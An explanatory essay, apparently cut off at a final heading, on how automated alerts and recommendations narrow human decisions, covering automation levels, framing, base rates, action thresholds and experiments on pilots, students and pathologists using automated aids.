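# How automated alerts and advice narrow human decisions

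## What an alert does to a decision that stays with a person

An automated alert is a signal a computer system gives, unasked, that something needs a person's attention. Aircraft, hospitals, control rooms and cars produce them, and the person receiving one is usually free to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments on a simple case. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small map in the corner of the screen showed the traffic around them. When the system predicted that another aircraft would come within three miles, a synthesized voice said "conflict conflict" or, in other runs, the border of the map turned red. The pilot could click on the other aircraft to show which way to route it, or could leave it alone. The experimenters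 had told the pilots that the system would miss some conflicts and give some false alarms.

The decision stayed with the pilot, but before the pilot made it, the alert had already changed when they turned from steering to the map and what they expected to find there. A person who may refuse every alert can still end up considering fewer courses of action, checking less, or feeling less free to disagree. This narrowing can be a loss, but it is sometimes the purpose of the alert, because a pilot with two tasks needs fewer places to look.

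Here, the operator is the person who receives the output and has formal authority to decide, such as a pilot, clinician, judge or officer. The option set is the actions that the operator can take or, in practice, considers. Most narrowing reduces what the operator considers. The rules still permit an action, but it no longer comes to mind or no longer seems worth the trouble.

### Levels of automation

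Automated systems influence decisions to different degrees. A status display shows current conditions, such as the positions of nearby aircraft, and leaves the operator to judge whether anything is wrong. An alarm, the simplest form of alert, automates that judgement by sounding when data cross a threshold. A recommendation goes further and proposes an action. A hard stop is an alert that blocks an action until someone other than the operator permits it, so the operator cannot override the alert (decide against it) alone.

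The usual scale for such differences comes from undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, they wanted to counter the notion, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not. Their table ran to three pages, but most engineers know the short form, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table below paraphrases this short form and adds what each level leaves to the operator.

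| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Find the options, choose and act |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | Choose among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or look for another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stop it in time |
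| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Remember to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | Perhaps never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the level numbers simply measure how much the computer helps, so level 3 may not be as mild as its number suggests. They ask who holds the power if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. An operator who receives a single suggestion at level 4 can at least see that it is only one option and wonder about the others. A list of three looks like a choice, but nothing on it shows what the computer left out.

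The computer may make the same proposal at levels 5 and 6, but the default differs. If a distracted operator fails to respond, the computer carries out the proposal at level 6 but not at level 5.

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for one elementary step of a decision and never meant it as guidance for designers. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it by separating four kinds of work that a machine can take over, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In this scheme, a status display mainly automates the acquisition of information and an alarm automates the analysis, while the decision nominally remains at level 1. A recommendation automates part of the decision, at level 3 if it offers a short list and at level 4 if it names one action. Hard stops fit the scale badly because at its middle levels the computer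 proposes and the person approves, and a hard stop reverses those roles.

### Framing and the other effects on judgement

The best-known evidence that presentation alone can sway a choice comes from a study that involved no machines. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the certain programme, while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three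 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how a problem is presented when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman explained this one by the way people value gains and losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less satisfaction than the one before, so people value saving 200 for certain more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death adds a little less distress, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. The wording determines whether the reader's reference point is everyone dead or everyone alive. Tversky and Kahneman define a decision frame more broadly than wording, as the decision-maker's whole conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, so a frame can also leave out some of the possible acts.

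Anchoring is the pull of a first value or suggestion on later judgement. Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of checking the available evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which an operator acts on a wrong alert or recommendation, and omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found the bias in both novices and experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of it with newer AI tools too, though its size varies with the task, the interface and the operator's accountability. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject automated advice that is better than the alternative.

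Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is refraining from action when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, an effect psychologists call "cry wolf", while misses reduce reliance.

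The cockpit experiments show why a single measure of "trust" would mislead, because lower compliance need not mean that an alert has failed. In the first, the two-state alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms across 80 aircraft. For the second, the experimenters lowered the alert's threshold, and it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Compliance fell, as the cry-wolf effect would predict, but the pilots steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe had expected steering to improve somewhat, reasoning that pilots can take their eyes off the traffic while a system that seldom misses is silent.

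### Four ways an alert narrows choice

An alert draws attention away from other tasks. An operator who looks at the traffic map stops watching the steering task, and anything unrelated to the alert has to wait. Silence also affects attention, because it frees the operator from watching whatever the system monitors. This helps as long as the system misses little, but when it does miss a problem, the operator may miss it too, which is called an omission error.

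By naming a condition, an alert also defines the problem. Once the voice has announced a conflict, the pilot thinks about how to respond and may not ask whether there is a conflict at all. Alerts also tend to arrive one at a time, and another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests that people can choose badly when they treat connected decisions separately. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both events. When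 the experimenters showed 86 respondents the combined options, all 86 chose the better pair. The experiment did not involve alerts, so applying it to them is an inference, but a nurse or controller who clears warnings one at a time is in a similar position.

A recommendation supplies the first option, often before the operator has thought of any. The operator then tends to ask whether that option is good enough, which is easier than working out which option is best. This anchoring can affect more than the immediate decision. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested.

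Finally, an alert can make disagreeing more burdensome. The operator may face extra clicks, a written justification, a delay, or the prospect of blame if they override the system and turn out to be wrong. Even small burdens matter. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people labelling data with AI assistance were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took more effort. A hard stop is the extreme case, since the operator cannot get past it by their own effort. Unlike attention, framing and anchoring, these burdens affect even an operator who knows the advice is wrong. Such an operator would be helped more by an easier way to reject the advice than by better information.

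### How often the alert is right

None of this shows that an operator should resist alerts. How far to follow one depends first on how often alerts of its kind are true, and that rate is often surprising. Suppose a condition is present in 1 of 1,000 cases, and an alert catches 99% of those cases but also sounds in 5% of the cases without the condition. Over 100,000 cases, the results are as follows.

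| | Alert sounds | Alert is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Condition absent | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All cases | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Of 5,094 alerts, 99 are true, or about 1.9%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure directly:

P(condition | alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

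An alert still raises the probability of the condition almost twentyfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 in 95,000. An operator therefore has excellent grounds for relying on the system when it gives no alert, but much weaker grounds for complying when it does.

Many people get this badly wrong. In *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, Johnson and Tubau (2015) describe a 1978 study that put nearly the same question to physicians, with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95%. When Arjun Manrai and collaborators asked a similar question at a single hospital decades later, 95% was again the most common answer, as Science News reported in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Wording makes a large difference too. In another study that Johnson and Tubau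 describe, 72% of participants solved a version that gave the facts as counts of people. Those participants were not the 1978 physicians, so the gap between 18% and 72% does not measure the effect of wording alone.

The difficulty persists. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, with the figures in percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and many of those who answered wrongly felt sure of their answers. The physicians as a group did not score significantly better than the students, although specialists and senior physicians outscored residents.

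An alert's trustworthiness therefore depends on how common the danger is as well as on the alert's error rates. Hefter and colleagues repeat an example from Germany's public health institute, in which a positive result from a rapid coronavirus test with fixed accuracy is right 2.0% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 are. Laboratory results on alerts need the same caution. In the first cockpit experiment, more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts, and 36 of the 46 two-state alerts were true. If only 1 aircraft in 1,000 were a conflict, the same system would be right in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 alerts. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that car collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false even with a sensitive detector.

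### When it pays to act

An alert that is usually false may still deserve action. Let p be the probability that the condition is present, F the cost of acting needlessly and M the cost of a miss, each measured against doing the right thing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the action is needless whenever the condition is absent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

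p > F / (F + M)

Physicians know this as the action threshold of Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and F for H gives the same expression. For the alert in the example, p is 1.9%, so acting is worthwhile only if a miss is a little over 50 times as bad as needless action. Some conditions easily exceed that ratio. In two examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

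In practice, the values of F and M in the formula depend on who weighs the harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of treatment against those of disease, and the threshold changes accordingly. The designer of an alert has also chosen a threshold, usually a low one because misses seem worse than false alarms. An operator who simply obeys the alert adopts the designer's weighing of those harms along with the designer's data.

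The formula also leaves out a third option, which is to check. Suppose that a check settles the question, and let C be the loss from making it. Checking is then better than either acting at once or doing nothing whenever C is smaller than both (1 − p) × F and p × M. If a miss is exactly 50 times as bad as a needless action, the alert in the example is almost at the threshold, and a check is worthwhile for any C up to about 97% of F. An operator who obeys or dismisses the alert by reflex loses this benefit.

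### Telling narrowing from rational deference

Following advice is not in itself a bias. An operator who follows a system that is rarely wrong may be reasoning well, and so may one who dismisses 98 alerts in 100. How often people agree with a machine therefore doesn't show whether it has narrowed their decisions harmfully. Better evidence comes from a comparison with people who work without the system. If people given wrong advice do worse than people given none, the advice has displaced judgements they would have got right. Another sign of narrowing is that people with the system stop looking at evidence they would otherwise have used, which experimenters can check by recording what they open, read or ask for.

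These findings need to be weighed against the system's benefits elsewhere. Suppose that unaided operators are right in 90% of cases and a system is right in 95%. An operator who always follows the system will be right more often, but will also repeat all of its errors, including many that the operator would have avoided alone. It can also be reasonable to skip a slow and expensive check on a source that is almost always right. The charge of bias is strongest when the contrary evidence was in plain view and quick to read, or when the system is too unreliable to justify the operator's deference. Based on earlier experiments, Wickens and Colcombe put that threshold at roughly 75% reliability. Below it, people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

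## The false engine-fire warning: experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick tested whether professional pilots would check an automated warning against their other instruments before acting on it. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that reports engine trouble gave a false engine-fire warning that the researchers had programmed.

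In *Automation Bias*, their 1998 paper on the study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that the flights gave the pilots chances to make both commission and omission errors. Pilots could make a commission error by acting on the false fire message. At other points the automation failed without any alert, so a pilot who had stopped cross-checking would make an omission error.

During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

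A missed fire could do far more harm than a needless shutdown, but the pilots could have checked the other cockpit indicators before acting. Their answers also show that they did not believe in shutting down the engine first and checking later; they knew the right procedure but did not follow it.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes a "phantom memory" among pilots in both the false engine-fire study and a 2001 follow-up with crews. Pilots justified the shutdown by saying they remembered several indicators that confirmed the fire, although the simulator had never displayed them. Mosier suggests that experience can work against a pilot here, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like expects the rest of the pattern and may see it when it is absent. A pilot's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence of a check. An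 accident investigator who had only interviews could wrongly conclude that these pilots had confirmed the fire.

The fire scenario cannot show how carefully the same pilots would have watched their instruments without an automated system. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state. The most detailed comparison, however, comes from a study of students.

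### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had the aid, which monitored the systems, announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

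Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on the other 6. The table shows the average number of correct responses, calculated from the means in Skitka's *Automation*. The unaided group's score in the third row is its total minus its other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
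| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. This difference is the best evidence that the aid, rather than ordinary lapses of attention, caused the omissions. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. Only 1 of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 9 followed all six.

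Over the whole session in the 1999 study, people with the aid did better than people without it. The paper's abstract says that the unaided group outperformed the aided group, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where the aid was wrong or silent. The gain was 0.13 per event and the loss was 0.52, so if those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. This figure is rough, since people might check more if an aid failed more often. The calculation also counts every event equally, although in an aircraft one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many missed button presses.

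Students who had the aid checked their instruments less than the others did, but their joystick steering was not measurably better. Both groups rated the work as equally difficult.

### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. People take shortcuts, and an aid that is usually right makes it easy to skip the monitoring. People also tend to work less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat the computer as a member of the team. They also defer to authority, and many consider computers cleverer than themselves.

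A pilot who takes the false fire message as a shortcut never consults the other indicators, while one who defers too much to the computer's authority may consult them, notice the conflict and still follow the computer.

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability are evidence against simple over-trust. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the aided students estimated both figures at about 82% on average. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. They thus underestimated the aid and considered it less reliable than the gauges, yet still followed it when the two disagreed. However, students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. They answered after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they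 had done.

To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave participants the gauge readings so that they did not have to check them. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was near or far away. Choices scored +1 if they followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges.

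The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether or not it was the computer. When the two were equally reliable, the students split about evenly. A second version, in which 69 other students imagined a warning about engine trouble in a car, also gave an average near zero. Skitka concluded that people made errors in the flight task because they failed to check the instruments, not because they read them and then discounted them.

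That conclusion is reasonable, but a written scenario is an easy test because it shows readers both sources, states how reliable each one is and requires no steering. Over-trust could still matter when people have to judge reliability for themselves. In the data-labelling experiment cited in the International AI Safety Report, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

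In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain automation bias and complacency mainly in terms of attention. Complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same processes, shaped by the person, the situation and the system.

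A pilot may also look at a normal reading without taking it in, a lapse of attention that falls between not looking and looking but disbelieving. This would make phantom memory easier to understand, since the pilot would have looked at the panel and later filled in what they assumed it had shown. The experiments above recorded what people did and remembered, not where they looked, so they cannot show how often this happened.

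Some evidence suggests that pilots respond sensibly to conflicting information once they notice it. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots who came across contradictory information while diagnosing a problem took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. If that is typical, the main difficulty in the cockpit is getting pilots to notice the contradiction in time.

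### Accountability, training and a second person

The explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop checking because nobody will ask them about it, holding them accountable should help. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable their pilots were, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, Mosier recounts that pilots who reported a stronger internal sense of accountability for their dealings with the automation verified its work more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and it may only show that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

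A later experiment with students gave clearer support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is compatible with the pilots' result, because professional pilots may already feel accountable when they enter a simulator, so an experimenter could add little to that feeling.

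Skitka tested whether a second crew member makes a crew more likely to notice problems. The 144 students were divided into 48 pairs and 48 working alone. In the pairs, one student flew while both watched the instruments, and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems to simulate other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students who flew alone. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The experiment does not show whether the second person did not reduce errors because of social loafing, because the arithmetic kept the co-pilot busy, or because both people relied on the same aid. Skitka reports that the bias also persisted in a parallel study of two-pilot crews.

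The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must verify them. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Neither the word on the screen nor the order to verify made a difference. Students who had learned about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors, about a third fewer than the 3.84 made after the ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results here broadly fit that conclusion, since even the best-trained group followed more than two wrong instructions in six on average. However, explaining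 the problem can reduce commission errors even when an order to verify does not.

A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of error is that a wrong instruction gives the operator something to doubt at a particular moment, while an event that the aid misses gives no such cue. To avoid omission errors, the operator has to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce.

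### Whether the bias needs a second task

Most of this evidence comes from people who were monitoring something else while flying real or simulated aircraft. In a 2017 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera questioned whether competition for attention causes automation bias, which also occurs in single-task experiments. One possible reason is that checking the machine's output can be demanding in itself. A clinician with nothing else to do may still accept a recommendation if verifying it means finding and comparing several records.

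The two positions are compatible if whether operators check depends on how much effort checking takes compared with how much they can spare. A second task leaves them less to spare, and a complicated check requires more. The data-labelling experiment fits this view, because participants corrected the AI less often when a correction took more work. The flight task fits less well. Reading an engine gauge takes little effort, but the students still failed to do it, perhaps because the joystick needed constant attention.

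Most of the single-task evidence comes from medicine, where researchers usually measure how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The clinician decides first, then sees the system's advice and decides again. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. Another estimate, pooled from studies of tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs, is that wrong computer advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if clinicians without the system made 20 errors in 100 cases, those who received wrong advice would make about 25.

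These percentages are much lower than the 65% in the student flight task, but they measure something different, because the students had no recorded judgement of their own to abandon. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer may find wrong advice easier to resist.

### Pathologists and an imperfect AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a single task with a working AI system. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The estimate matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If the pathologist puts the percentage too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and get a false negative, which could misdirect treatment.

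The experts first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later they judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. They made half of the judgements in each round under a ten-second countdown. The estimates, including the mistaken ones, came from a real image-recognition model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, the experimenters checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

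Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 changes by all 560 aided judgements to get a bias rate of about 7%, within the range in Goddard's review. But this error was impossible in many of the 560, because the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert's first answer was right. On the other hand, 7% might be too high because some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI's advice. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary a good deal, and no group judged the images a second time without the AI.

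Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. But the errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The experimenters did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases.

They also measured anchoring, using the distance that each expert moved towards the advice. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's advice and F the final estimate, their measure is

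reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The average was 0.51 overall, and it was significantly higher, in the statistical sense, with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48).

The measure ignores direction. An expert who moves from 20% to 10% after seeing advice of 40% has moved away from the advice, but still scores 0.25. The experimenters therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's advice. It gave the first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the advice a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Even these figures may overstate the influence of the advice, because the expert looked at the same image as the AI and could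 have moved towards its answer independently.

Giving the AI's estimate a weight of about one half can be rational, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually a good strategy. Research on advice from other people finds that people move only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, which is often too little. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor. They moved less than they did towards good estimates, so they could partly tell the difference.

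More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But those who were more confident in their AI-aided estimates had moved further towards its advice. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, or confidence may have made them less inclined to check its advice. Either way, an expert's confidence in an aided judgement is a poor sign that the expert reached it independently.

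## The flight-planning experiment: how an early suggestion changes what people consider

The pathologists judged each image alone before they saw the AI's estimate. Many systems, however, give advice before the operator has formed a view, and that advice is often a plan instead of a number. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this situation with airline pilots who had to reroute flights around storms. They wanted to know how a computer-generated plan changes the data and routes that people explore, and how people then judge those routes.

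Rerouting suits this question because there are many possible paths and no simple way to rank them. A pilot has to weigh safety, fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort, using forecasts that may be wrong.

### Three tools for the same task

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked at a computer with two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its planned route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other showed the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for up to four routes. The experimenters assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the software.

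Pilots using the sketching tool drew a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. Pilots using the constraints tool could also set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic tool had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as a case began, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told this group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

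The constraints and automatic tools both reach level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests one option, but they differ in who starts the search. All three groups could see the same weather data, and every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

In the first case, pilots planned a flight from Portland to Northbrook with a line of thunderstorms across its path. All 30 went north of the storm, but the computer's suggestion seemed to influence which route they took. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose exactly the one it proposed. Only two of the ten sketchers drew that route, and six stayed farther from the storm.

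Because the pilots had been thinking aloud, Layton and colleagues could trace this difference to a particular moment. A sketcher built his route leg by leg, and partway along he had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storm for one more leg. To decide, he zoomed in on the map, saw how close the shorter path ran to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country. It cleared the storm and saved fuel, and most of them saw no reason to examine it more closely.

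Both routes were reasonable, so the sketchers' closer look did not improve their decisions. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they admit that they had not expected the difference in this case. When they prepared it, they too had looked at the computer's route without considering that the storm might move.

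### Case 3: a gap between two storms

The experimenters chose the third case because the computer's suggestion was poor. The flight had left Cheyenne two minutes earlier for San Antonio. The case used real weather records, with thunderstorms scattered over much of the way. Their tops were between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. One of the tallest storms was directly on the planned route.

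The computer searched for the shortest route with no turbulence and no precipitation. The forecast map showed a gap between two large, severe storm cells in the east, and a route through the gap met both limits because it touched neither cell. The computer treated the forecast as certain, with no way to represent the chance that the cells would move or grow. A pilot would know that summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile and that these two could merge. The route also passed extremely close to where an intense cell was forecast.

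The computer would propose a better route, to the west, if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic suggestion used the strictest settings, which sound the safest but produced the more dangerous route.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching tool chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the constraints tool and four of the ten with the automatic tool. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. If the tool made no difference, randomly dividing these five pilots between two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time.

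The counts are also weak evidence about timing. The automatic tool suggested a route unasked and the constraints tool did so only on request, yet their results in Case 3 differ by a single pilot. In the first case, nine out of ten pilots took the computer's route with either tool. Receiving a finished route may matter more than whether the pilot asked for it. The order of the cases complicates the comparison, because the computer had made two good suggestions before the bad one, so some trust would have been sensible.

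The pilots' spoken reasoning is the stronger evidence. It shows how the four in the automatic group could end up with a route they knew enough to reject.

### Why the pilots' mistake was not simple overreliance

Layton and colleagues' records of what the pilots did are hard to reconcile with the obvious explanation, that the pilots relied too much on the computer and did not bother to think of anything else. Layton and colleagues call that explanation shallow. They counted the pilots in each group who planned routes in more than one direction around the weather, such as both north and south of a storm.

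| Pilots out of ten who planned routes in more than one direction | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, the group that received the bad suggestion explored the most. Nine of its ten pilots worked out a route in another direction, compared with five of the sketchers. All 30 pilots in the experiment also displayed the radar map for this case. The pilots in the engine-fire study acted without checking their other instruments. The flight-planning pilots looked at the evidence and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time, but some still chose badly.

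They erred in how they compared the routes. Several pilots in the automatic group first noted the eastern suggestion, then produced a western route by sketching it or changing the limits. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes over the last third of the flight, and rejected it. Seeing no other plausible route, they went back to the eastern one the computer had suggested.

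The pilots made the mistake of rejecting the western route on a single criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the eastern one. They also wrongly accepted the eastern route by default and showed no sign of having considered what the storms on either side of it might do. A suggestion already on the screen has an advantage here because pilots need a reason to abandon it, whereas they examine any alternative before accepting it. The effect resembles anchoring, although the eastern route prevailed mainly because the pilots rejected the western one on a test they did not apply to the eastern one in the same way.

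A pilot with the constraints tool reacted differently to similar turbulence, treating it as a flaw to fix in his route. He had drawn a western route, found moderate turbulence near the end, and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He then compared two western routes and chose one, noting that he might have to change it as the weather developed.

One of the pilots who rejected the western route and took the computer's suggestion said in the debriefing, with no new information, that he would prefer the western route. This is some evidence that the suggestion had affected how he reached his choice rather than his idea of a good route. If he had decided to trust the computer's judgment over his own, he would probably not have rejected its advice a few minutes later.

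Operators can therefore consider fewer possibilities even when they have several options on the screen. These pilots had produced a real alternative themselves, but they no longer considered that the forecast might be wrong, which was the best reason for choosing that alternative.

### What pilots missed without a suggestion

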